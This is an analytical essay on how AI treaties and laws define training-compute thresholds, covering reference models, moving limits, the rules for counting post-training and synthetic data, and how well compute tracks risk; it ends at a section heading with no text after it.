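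Because the test depends on what a developer can reasonably expect, the developer could apply it before training by forecasting scores from smaller runs. But at the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10²⁶ FLOP, so developers would have had to estimate the scores of a reference model that nobody had published, and then defend the estimate to a regulator. A named model with published scores would be easier to use until new models come close to full marks on the same benchmarks. After that, the scores can't distinguish a model that matches the reference from one that is far stronger.

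Legislators dropped the clause. According to the law firm Orrick (2024), by July the bill covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. The blogger thezvi thought in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the new definition severely weakened the bill. He had a point, because the bill would no longer extend to smaller runs as training methods improved, and it would gradually stop covering some larger runs as chips got cheaper. At the prices Scher and colleagues assume for late 2025, 10²⁶ FLOP costs roughly $100 million, so any further fall in prices would have raised the compute threshold in practice above 10²⁶. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

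### A fixed number taken from a named model

Scher and colleagues describe their ban at 10²⁴ FLOP as "slightly below" the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. They wanted a margin for improvements in training methods. If those improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the margin lasts one year. If a treaty took longer than that to come into effect, the margin would be gone before the ban started, and only their separate restrictions on research would slow further gains.

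Once states have signed, however, enforcing the limit requires no further information about V3. Inspectors compare each planned run with 10²⁴ FLOP, so an error in the original estimate of V3's training compute makes no legal difference.

A model like V3 is also a better reference because its developer has published its size and the amount of data it was trained on. GPT-4's details are secret. If a treaty used GPT-4 as the reference, a model like Llama 3.1-405B would be at nearly twice the limit according to Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, but it would be allowed if GPT-4 actually took twice as much compute as estimated. Negotiators who wanted to use a closed model would first have to persuade the company to open its records.

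A treaty can also set a numerical limit that happens to fall near a known model's training compute. Tolga Bilge's *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*, another of the drafts that Scholefield and colleagues review, prohibits training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth more than the estimate for GPT-4. It therefore has much the same effect as the pause letter if "powerful" is interpreted in terms of training compute, but avoids the dispute over that word.

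### A threshold left to the safety institutes

Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, specifies neither a numerical compute threshold nor a reference model. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold, decide how to count compute towards it and revise it over time. They could also add other measures, so they could adopt any of the designs discussed here.

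A developer could cross this threshold without breaking the treaty, but would have to let public testers examine the model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings, and would face audits of its security and management. The same rules would apply to an international laboratory.

Scholefield and colleagues write that states must ensure that a model's development pauses if the institutes determine that it poses an unacceptable risk, through loss of control, some other malfunction or malicious use. They also write that the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, which is a different standard. Since current tests can't certify a model as safe, the institutes may often be unable to reach either conclusion. The developer could then continue under the first standard but would have to stop under the second.

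The treaty sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that the institutes could ask developers to show that risks stay below set levels, as other dangerous industries do. Their example is the US nuclear regulator's goal of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core. Engineers can estimate that chance from the known ways pumps and valves fail, but nobody has a comparable method for a model that might escape human control.

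### A limit that follows the largest run

The pause letter quotes OpenAI as suggesting that the most advanced projects might one day agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute" used for new models. One way to do this is to tie the limit to the largest training run so far.

Suppose a treaty forbids any training run larger than the current record, and the record is Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone complies, the record never changes, so the treaty might as well have stated that number as the limit. Only a violation can raise the limit: if one government secretly trains a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the others find out, they may all legally do the same. The drafters could exclude illegal runs from the record, but then the limit is a fixed number again. A stricter treaty that forbade runs above a tenth of the record would have the same problem at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

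A treaty could instead let each new run exceed the record by 10 percent. After 24 records, the limit would be about 9.8 times its starting value (1.1²⁴). At one record every three months, that would take six years. To match the recent fivefold yearly growth, developers would need to set about 17 records a year, or one every three weeks.

Large runs take much longer than three weeks, but a developer might not need separate runs. If further training of an existing model counts towards that model's total, a company could pause each time the total had grown by 10 percent, declare a record and resume training. It would reach ten times the old record with no more compute than a single run of that size. If every record required a new model trained from scratch, the 24 runs together would take about 97 times the compute of the original record.

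Allowing a 10 percent increase per year, rather than per record, would close this gap. The limit would take 24 years to rise tenfold, however many records anyone set. That is closer to what OpenAI described, but after the first year the limit would depend only on the date, and no reference model would be needed.

A limit based on the largest training run to date also requires knowing how much compute that run used. If the outside guesses of more than 10²⁷ FLOP for 2026 are right, a treaty based on public figures would forbid some companies from repeating runs they have already done. A treaty based on the true figures would depend on what the companies disclosed, and they would have a reason to exaggerate, because a higher record would allow everyone larger runs. Inspectors would have to check the disclosures by reconstructing finished runs from old logs.

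### How many models each limit would catch

The moving limit looks much better as a trigger for reporting. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models that fixed and moving thresholds would capture up to 2028. They had rules like the European Union's AI Act in mind and assumed no ban.

The forecasters used 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. They assumed that total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40 percent of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. They divided this training compute among models by size. In past years, models within a factor of ten of the largest had accounted for about 90 percent of training compute, and the next tenfold band for most of the rest. The largest run alone had accounted for between 5 and 50 percent. The forecasters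 filled each band with randomly sized models until its compute ran out, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times with different assumptions.

The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
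| Above 10²⁷ FLOP, total by year's end | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because those for the fixed thresholds give running totals and the one for the moving threshold counts only new models. Subtracting each year's median from the next year's gives a fairer comparison. On that basis, the number of new models above 10²⁵ FLOP would rise from about 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, while the number near the frontier would barely change.

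Historical data also support this. The number of models trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest model's was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Over the same period, the total number of models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP rose from 0 to 19.

Kumar and Manning report that their intervals contain every count from those four years, but this is a weak test because they used the same years to build the simulation. Epoch AI separately expects around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, which is better support because it falls within Kumar and Manning's interval of 12 to 38. The database leaves out many obscure models, so the forecasts are probably too low, especially for thresholds far below the frontier.

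The count near the frontier stays flat largely because of the assumptions. If the largest run takes a similar share of all training compute each year, only a limited number of other runs can be near its size. At most two developers could train at that scale if the share were 50 percent, and at most twenty if it were 5 percent. The count would therefore stop being flat if the number of companies able to pay for frontier runs suddenly rose.

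Still, there is a good case for a relative threshold. It continues to cover only the few developers with the largest projects, while a fixed threshold gradually takes in companies whose models are years behind. Under a relative threshold, a regulator with enough staff to examine 15 models in 2025 would still have about enough in 2028. The largest training runs are also the most likely to produce abilities that nobody has seen or tested. Kumar and Manning say the choice depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. The case for a ban rests mostly on absolute compute, because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a rival company trains a bigger one.

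A ban would also stop the frontier from moving further ahead of other developers, and that movement keeps the number of models above the threshold stable. Once the largest permitted run stops growing, other developers catch up as chips get cheaper. Under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, a threshold at a tenth of the largest permitted run would be 10²³ FLOP. A run of that size costs about $100,000 at the prices Scher and colleagues assume. Many universities and small companies could afford that, so the regulator would have far more than 15 models a year to examine.

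## What counts as one training run

A limit on training compute needs a rule for which compute to count. Developers build a model in stages and usually discard many trial runs. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP can allow or forbid the same model, depending on which stages and trial runs the treaty counts.

Drafters could count the compute used in each training run separately. They could use a cumulative count, which adds up every stage of training behind a model's parameters. Or they could count the whole development project, including the experiments and abandoned attempts that the developer learned from.

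A company might use 2 × 10²³ FLOP on small trials, then abandon a pre-training run after 4 × 10²³ FLOP. It might then start again from random parameters, finish pre-training with 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and turn the result into a product with four post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each.

| Way of counting | What it includes | Total (FLOP) | Under a ban at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run alone | The largest single run | 9.5 × 10²³ | Allowed |
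| Cumulative | Pre-training and the four post-training runs | 1.31 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Whole project | All of that, plus the trials and the abandoned run | 1.91 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

Counting each run alone is easiest for an inspector, who only needs to know what the chips are doing now. It is also the easiest method to evade, because a developer can stop, save the model and call the next stage a new run. A cumulative count prevents this but requires records of the model's history. Counting a whole project's compute measures a company's research effort more than the strength of any one model, and it has no natural starting point, because staff may now be using what they learned from a trial three years ago in five different models.

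### One run at a time

Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They define post-training as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training", which makes each later stage a separate run. Their Article IV prohibits any run above the limit, so they count each run separately.

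The company in the example would therefore comply with the draft. Its pre-training is 5 percent below the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and each post-training run is below a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. The draft doesn't limit the number of post-training runs, so after 100 of them the model could have been trained with almost 10²⁵ FLOP in total, about ten times what the ban appears to allow.

The American and Chinese inspectors could refuse any of these runs, but the draft doesn't require them to add up the compute from earlier ones, so the real limit would depend on their discretion.

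A developer could also do a long series of runs below 10²² FLOP, which need no approval. The limit on hardware makes up for this gap in the definition. Anyone may keep at most 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and at the speed the drafters assume, a hundred such runs would take about two years on those chips.

The ban could settle this case with one added sentence that defines a model's training compute as the sum of the operations in every run that changed its parameters or the parameters it started from.

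The draft's border between pre-training and post-training also makes the legality of a run depend on the order of its stages. Pre-training lasts until the developer starts adapting the model to particular tasks or fields, and it can include reinforcement learning. A company could therefore do 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training on text, then 3 × 10²³ of general reinforcement learning, and legally count all 9 × 10²³ as pre-training. If it first fine-tuned the model briefly on medical questions, the same reinforcement learning would count as post-training and exceed the 10²³ limit. A cumulative count avoids this because the total is the same in any order.

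### Short and long number formats

Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Shorter formats are less precise but faster, and an H100 does about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit format as in 16-bit. A treaty has to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one.

Scher and colleagues would count every run's operations in two ways, as a plain total and as the equivalent number in 16-bit format, and use the higher figure. If a developer performs 9 × 10²³ operations in 8-bit format, the 16-bit equivalent is 4.5 × 10²³, so the plain total applies and the developer gains nothing by choosing the shorter format. In 32-bit format, the same number of operations converts to 1.8 × 10²⁴, which is over the limit.

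These conversions assume that an operation's weight is proportional to its number of bits. The drafters use that method to compare chip speeds, but their definition of FLOP doesn't give a conversion rate.

The definition also doesn't say whether to compare the two totals for the whole run or separately for each format. Most runs mix formats, and the choice can decide whether a run is legal. Suppose a run uses 6 × 10²³ operations in 8-bit format and 3 × 10²³ in 32-bit. For the whole run, the plain total is 9 × 10²³, and so is the 16-bit equivalent (half of the 8-bit operations plus double the 32-bit ones), so the run is legal. If an inspector instead takes the higher figure for each format and adds them, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁴ (6 × 10²³ plus 6 × 10²³), and the run is forbidden.

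The European Commission (2025) chose a simpler method in its guidelines on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers count all operations equally, whatever the number format. The two methods give the same result for training in 16 bits or fewer. The European rule is more lenient for longer formats, but that seems a minor drawback for a rule that is hard to misread.

Integer operations are another possible gap. The draft by Scher and colleagues refers to "mathematical operations" but gives the unit as floating-point operations, so a developer who trained partly with integers could argue that the integer operations don't count. California's SB 1047, as quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, covered "integer or floating-point operations", and a treaty could copy those words.

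### Models that already exist

The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP exists because of models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using those already published, but large modifications to them need many chips, which governments can control.

Without a special rule, a cumulative count would work badly for models that already exceed the limit. Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 38 times a limit of 10²⁴, so any further training would be illegal, even by a hospital adapting the model to its own paperwork. Fine-tuning Llama on ten million tokens takes only about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and anyone with a few suitable chips could do it unnoticed. If the treaty instead ignored the earlier training and applied the ordinary limit to new runs, a company could legally add 10²⁴ FLOP to DeepSeek-V3, a third of the model's original compute.

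The limit of 10²³ is a compromise between these outcomes. It allows DeepSeek-V3 about 3 percent more training, or roughly 450 billion tokens. It allows Llama 3.1-405B, which uses all its parameters on each token, about 0.3 percent more, or 41 billion tokens. Because the limit is fixed, it is strictest for the largest models, which suits a ban.

In their notes, the drafters say this limit "is meant to apply to" models created before the agreement. But the text of Article IV covers any post-training run, and it would probably prevail over the notes in a dispute. Under that text, a company that pre-trained a small new model with 10²³ FLOP and then used 2 × 10²³ for reinforcement learning would break the treaty, even though its total compute would be less than a third of what the ban allows for a single pre-training run.

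Like the main limit, this one applies to each run separately, so several runs could together exceed it. One team could add 9 × 10²² FLOP to DeepSeek-V3 and publish the result, and a second team could then add as much again. To prevent this, the treaty could allow a total of 10²³ FLOP for each older model and everything derived from it, counted from the day the agreement takes effect, no matter who does the training. Anyone modifying a published model would then need to know how much training others had already added. There would often be no record of runs below 10²² FLOP, because nobody has to report them.

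### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates the attempts it learns from. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the compute if the developer trains on every attempt.

Text generation takes a much larger share of the compute if the developer discards most attempts. When a model makes 16 attempts of equal length at each task and the developer trains it only on the best one, generating the text takes 32 operations per parameter for every token kept, and training on that token takes six. About 84 percent of the compute therefore goes into generating text. A run that needs 9 × 10²² FLOP to adjust the parameters would use about 5.7 × 10²³ in total, so it could be just within the post-training limit or nearly six times the limit, depending on whether generating text counts.

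The draft by Scher and colleagues is best read as counting the computation used to generate and score training material. It lists reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play" as training runs, and self-play is largely a model generating its own practice material. Still, a company could have the model write its attempts on Monday, describe that as ordinary use, and train on the best of them on Tuesday. The draft's definition doesn't clearly make both days part of the same run. A treaty could close this gap by counting all operations used to generate or score material for training, whether or not the developer keeps the material.

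### Synthetic data

Developers also train models on synthetic data, meaning text or other material that a model has generated. The draft doesn't count the compute used to generate this data, because generating text with fixed parameters doesn't optimize anything and so isn't a training run. Scher and colleagues include data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, and the technical body could presumably keep it off the whitelist. But if the body allows the method, the draft doesn't limit how much developers can use it.

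Generating synthetic training data can take far more compute than the training itself. Generating a trillion tokens with Llama 3.1-405B takes about 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, while training a 7-billion-parameter model on those tokens takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP.

The European Commission includes this compute when it checks whether a model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP. It also includes compute used to generate data that is later discarded, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. If the developer of the 7-billion-parameter model had used Llama to generate ten trillion tokens and kept one trillion, the total would be about 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 200 times the figure for training alone.

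The guidelines make an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. That exception is reasonable in a law about safety reports, but under a ban a developer could use it to get around the limit by posting its synthetic data online before training on it. A treaty could limit the exception to data that the developer neither generated nor commissioned.

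Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data creates a problem for a treaty that leaves people free to use existing models, because compute from ordinary use can then count toward the threshold. A chatbot company generates huge amounts of text for its customers and might later train on some of the conversations. Under the broad European wording, the compute used to generate those conversations would count, even though nobody generated them for training. Drafters could limit the rule to data generated for training, but inspectors would then have to judge the company's intentions. A rule that covers any generated data used in training would be easier to apply.

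The guidelines also leave out the compute used to train the model that generates the data, even though a student model can gain much of its ability from a strong teacher model.

### Failed runs and searches for good settings

A run can fail because of a hardware fault or because the model stops improving. If the developer resumes from a saved copy, the earlier compute still helped produce the parameters and should count. The draft by Scher and colleagues suggests this, because it treats pre-training as continuing until the developer starts adapting the model, but it does not mention interruptions. A treaty could state that a resumed run counts as part of the original run.

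If the developer starts again from random parameters, only what the staff learned carries over from the failed run. Under the draft, these are two separate runs, each with its own limit. The European Commission also doesn't count compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", including failed experiments with synthetic data. This is sensible, as long as the developer can't declare a run a failure and keep the model. Under a ban, the failed run should also stay below the limit, because a model that its developer considers a failure may still be dangerous.

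Hyperparameter searches are harder to classify. Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses before training, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. To find good values, the developer trains many small models with different settings and compares the results. Scher and colleagues list "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" as training runs.

If a search counts as one run, 200 trial models at 6 × 10²¹ FLOP each add up to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the search is illegal. If each trial counts separately, none is large enough to require reporting. The wording favours treating the search as one run, but the text doesn't define "large-scale", and a developer could spread the trials over several months and call them separate studies.

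Adding the search to the final model's total would not help much, since the same search may serve several models. A better rule would leave it out of each model's total but require developers to report all their training compute every year, including runs below 10²² FLOP. Inspectors could then question a laboratory that did hundreds of small runs but never trained a large model. This rule would use a project count for reporting, where an unclear starting date does less harm than in a prohibition.

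### Models assembled from parts

Developers can train several copies of a model separately and then combine them, for example by averaging their parameters. Ten teams could each take a copy of a new base model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and add 9 × 10²² FLOP of post-training in a different subject. They could then average the ten resulting models.

Suppose a developer trains several models separately, each within the limits proposed by Scher and colleagues, and then averages their parameters. The averaging takes hardly any compute, and it is doubtful whether it "optimizes" the parameters. Their draft therefore doesn't clearly address the combined model, and a developer would take that as permission to build it.

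The European Commission requires developers to include the compute behind all the parameters they combine, but its guidelines don't explain how to count parts built from the same base model. Adding the ten complete training histories gives 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but counts the base model ten times. Counting it once gives 1.4 × 10²⁴. Both totals exceed 10²⁴. With a base model of 10²³ FLOP and only four teams, the totals would be 7.6 × 10²³ and 4.6 × 10²³. A lower limit could fall between those two totals, and whether the model exceeded it would then depend on the counting method. A treaty should say that developers add the compute behind every part and count each operation once.

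A related technique is to copy a trained model's parameters into a larger new model and continue training, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a company that copied parameters from Llama 3.1-405B could claim that it was pre-training a new model, with a fresh allowance of 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector would call that post-training of an older model, with an allowance of 10²³ FLOP. Both readings are plausible, because the draft defines pre-training as the run that "initially" optimizes the parameters, and only some of them would be new. The European rule also resolves this ambiguity, because it counts the compute behind any parameters that a developer uses as a starting point.

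### Existing rules as treaty language

Negotiators could borrow from other counting rules that legislators and researchers have written for laws that impose duties. The table shows how each rule, if adapted to a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, would treat the company with 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP of pre-training and four post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each.

| Rule | When later training counts | Total for the example (FLOP) | Result |
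|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, cumulative count | Always, if the same developer does it | 1.31 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| European Commission, one-third rule | When another developer's modification exceeds a third of the original compute | 9.5 × 10²³, if four other companies do the later runs | Allowed |
| SB 1047 | Only if the starting model is already above the limit | 9.5 × 10²³ | Allowed |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | When it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, in one run or several | 1.31 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

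The AI Act is the most complete model for a treaty. Its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training", and an explanatory recital extends this to activities intended to improve the model before deployment. The European Commission goes further and treats everything a developer does after the main pre-training run starts as work on the same model, including updates after release. Developers must estimate the total before that run begins and then track it.

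A ban would need a stricter margin of error. The guidelines accept estimates accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer who reported 9 × 10²³ FLOP might actually use 1.17 × 10²⁴. To ensure that training runs stay below 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors could approve only reported totals up to about 7.7 × 10²³, or require exact logs once training begins.

These rules have little history of enforcement. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The power to fine developers began only on 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

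The count also changes when a different company does the training. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk.

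The European Commission made the limit relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, and it didn't want to discourage people from modifying small ones. In a ban, a relative limit would work against the drafters' aim by allowing the most additional training on the largest models. Anyone could add almost 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP to a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, but only 3.3 × 10²² to a model trained with 10²³. The rule would also let a laboratory hand its model to a friendly company for further training. A treaty would do better to count the compute used to train a given set of parameters, regardless of who owns the chips.

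SB 1047 used a fixed amount. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the final text covered a new model made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model. A fixed amount suits older models better, and Scher and colleagues use one for the same purpose. But the bill appears to have ignored fine-tuning if the starting model was below 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fine-tuned it with another 9 × 10²⁵, and the bill would not have covered the result even though the total was nearly twice the threshold. The same gap in a ban would let almost any developer use nearly twice the allowed compute.

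### Where the 15 percent comes from

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed their rule for the American executive order of 2023, which didn't say whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They wanted to include fine-tuning only when it was large enough to amount to retraining in disguise, because much fine-tuning just makes a model follow instructions or behave better, and regulators can't keep track of it. By the end of 2024, the website Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Llama.

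To find that point, they used the 2022 *Chinchilla* study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, which measured how loss (the error in predicting text) falls as pre-training grows. Loss in that study varied by about 1 percent by chance, so they took a fall of 2 percent as the smallest reliable improvement. They assumed that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The extra compute needed is then:

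0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This is 14.4 percent more compute than the original run, which they rounded up to 15.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. With the value of −0.05 that Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, the same calculation gives about 50 percent. A more basic weakness is that the formula describes pre-training, where more compute means more of the same kind of training. It isn't based on experiments with fine-tuning, which can teach a model particular skills without lowering its average loss much. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved a language model's performance on practical tasks using 0.1 to 1 percent of its pre-training compute. The 15 percent figure is therefore the added compute that detectably changes average loss, and a dangerous skill could appear with much less.

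Their rule does add up successive rounds of fine-tuning, a feature that Scher and colleagues should copy. In the example, one post-training run uses 9.5 percent of the original compute and doesn't count. A second brings the share to 19 percent, so both count, and the total rises from 9.5 × 10²³ to 1.13 × 10²⁴.

Tracking thousands of small modifications is less of a concern for a ban than for reporting duties, because under a cumulative limit a small modification makes a new model illegal only if that model was already very close to the limit. Older models above the limit would need a separate allowance for modifications, such as the 10²³ FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

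### How large post-training has become

The case for ignoring small amounts of post-training depends on the amounts usually being small. Pistillo and Villalobos write that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent, but their source is from 2023. The share appears to have grown since then, judging by DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek made R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, by post-training the base version of V3. Scher and colleagues give totals of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10²⁴ for R1.

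The difference between the two totals is 10²⁴ FLOP for post-training, or a third of the compute used for V3. Both totals are rounded to a single digit, so the true difference could be a small fraction of that or nearly twice as much. Outsiders can't check whether post-training takes a similar share for the leading closed models. The European Commission expects the compute used for modifications to increase, and says it wrote its one-third rule mainly for the future.

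If a third is even roughly right, most developers of reasoning models would exceed the 15 percent rule, so it would no longer single out unusual cases. The separate limit proposed by Scher and colleagues would become much stricter than it looks. A developer who divided 9 × 10²³ FLOP equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning would exceed the 10²³ limit more than fourfold, even though a single pre-training run of the same total size would be legal. Drafters could remove the separate limit for new models, but if they still counted each run alone, a developer could use almost 10²⁴ FLOP for each stage. A cumulative limit would apply to the total however a developer divided the compute, so negotiators wouldn't have to guess how large post-training will become.

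## How well training compute tracks danger

Existing laws use compute thresholds as filters. When a model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to examine it more closely and report the results. A treaty that bans training above a threshold has no such second step, so it would prevent a harmless model from being built, where existing laws would only require an unnecessary evaluation. Missing a dangerous model that took little compute to train is equally bad under both approaches.

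### From a filter to a ban

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute limits, but only as an "initial filter". Training compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They want regulators to use it to choose which models to evaluate, and then to base safety requirements mainly on the results of those evaluations. The AI Act roughly follows this pattern, since a developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP can still try to show that it poses no systemic risk.

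*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too imperfect a proxy "to define conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead", which is how treaty drafters intend to use it.

Several of Heim and Koessler's arguments still apply to a ban, including that developers can estimate compute before training and that outsiders can check it without seeing a model's design. Being able to check compute this way matters even more between rival governments than between a company and its own regulator.

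One argument for compute thresholds is that a high one affects only rich companies and spares universities and startups. That argument doesn't apply to a low threshold, because a training run at the level where Scher and colleagues would start requiring approval costs only about $10,000.

Heim and Koessler also say that compute limits are hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that a threshold gives developers one more reason to look for methods that need less compute. That incentive is far greater under a ban, where such methods may be the only legal way to build a stronger model, than under a filter, where they help a developer avoid some scrutiny.

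The main difficulty is that compute tracks risk only crudely. When a threshold is used to select models for evaluation, evaluators can correct its mistakes, but a ban has no such later check. Heim and Koessler conclude that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. Scher and colleagues do the reverse, proposing a ban that starts at a tenth of the compute at which the AI Act requires an evaluation and a hundredth of that at which the American executive order required a report.

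Whether to ban every model above a compute limit or use the limit only to select models for evaluation depends on how much harm a missed dangerous model would do. Suppose 100 planned models exceed the limit and one of them is dangerous. Each evaluation costs $1 million, each harmless model is worth $1 billion, and evaluators have a 90 percent chance of spotting the dangerous one. Evaluating all 100 would cost $100 million and leave a 10 percent chance of disaster, while banning them would forgo the $99 billion that the harmless models were worth. On these invented figures, the ban is better if the disaster would cost more than about $1 trillion.

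Human extinction would be far worse than that, so Scher and colleagues can accept many false alarms. But if there is only one chance in a thousand that any of the 100 models is dangerous, the ban is better only if the disaster would cost more than about $1,000 trillion. The example also assumes that a model does no harm before evaluators test it, which the drafters doubt.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly distinguishes registration rules from rules that stop people from deploying models. If a registration rule covers too many models, some companies do extra paperwork. Rules that block deployment need careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can adapt. However, the paper adds that compute and cost may be the only tenable proxies until governments can evaluate AI risks well. Governments can't yet do so reliably, which somewhat supports the drafters'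 use of a compute threshold.

An unnecessary ban could last much longer than an unnecessary precaution. Heim and Koessler accept precautions based on compute alone if regulators can lift them once they prove unnecessary. Regulators normally learn this by testing the model, but under a ban there is no model to test. States could in principle still lift the ban, but the evidence for doing so would have to come from smaller models or from theory.

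### Hooker's objections

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, rejects fixed compute thresholds even as filters. She argues that more compute doesn't reliably produce a more capable model, that nobody can predict which abilities appear at which scale, and that a compute count leaves out much of what makes a system risky. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the limited role of a filter. That reply doesn't help defend a ban, which would use the threshold as more than a filter, so her objections need separate answers.

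Her evidence that bigger isn't always better comes from public models. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years.

These comparisons are based on parameter counts, but a small model can take a lot of compute to train. By the usual formula, training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as training 180 billion parameters on 667 billion tokens. The examples therefore overstate the problem for a rule that counts operations. They also compare older models with newer ones built with better data and methods. Hooker is right that these improvements matter, and they make a fixed limit less reliable over time.

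Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published when GPT-4 was still current, answered this kind of criticism by arguing that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was a good answer then, but it is weaker now that Grok 4 hasn't shown a clear lead over smaller models. Outsiders also can't check whether the pattern holds for the leading closed models of 2026.

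Hooker's point about prediction has held up better. Scaling laws forecast loss, but results on actual tasks are often erratic. Researchers also commonly fit the curves to fewer than 100 models. Coding performance has followed a fairly predictable curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have appeared suddenly or declined for a while as models grew.

Hooker concludes that there is little scientific support for any exact threshold. Scher and colleagues start from the same uncertainty and conclude that governments should stop well short of the point where danger might begin. The two conclusions are compatible, because uncertainty about where danger begins weakens any claim that a particular threshold is correct or that a higher one is safe. The drafters still need a reason to think that danger is near enough to justify stopping, and Hooker's essay does not provide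 one.

She also points out that a compute threshold doesn't distinguish between two models trained with the same compute, even if only one has had safety training. This is a minor fault if the threshold only selects models for evaluation, because the evaluation would reveal the difference, but a ban applies without one. The drafters can answer that safety training may fail or that someone may remove it, but this justifies ignoring it only if the model would be dangerous without it.

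Another objection is that several models, each well below a threshold, might together do things that none could do alone, especially if they can use tools or search for information. A limit on single training runs doesn't address this, though Aguirre's cap on the speed of connected models partly does.

Some of what Hooker wrote about coverage is out of date. In mid-2024 she wrote that no deployed model met the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and only a handful met the European one. A year later dozens of models had passed the European threshold, and Grok-3 was well above the American one. Her complaint that nobody had justified the numbers is still fair for most of the drafts, though MIRI has since given reasons for a limit below the frontier.

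Hooker proposes examining the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked by an index of several risk measures, instead of using fixed numbers. That could work well for a regulator with a fixed number of staff, but a ban based on the same ranking would become stricter every year, even if none of the models was dangerous. If states banned anything that ranked with last year's top 5 percent, developers would release only weaker models this year, and the top 5 percent of those would set a lower limit for next year.

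### Abilities gained without more training compute

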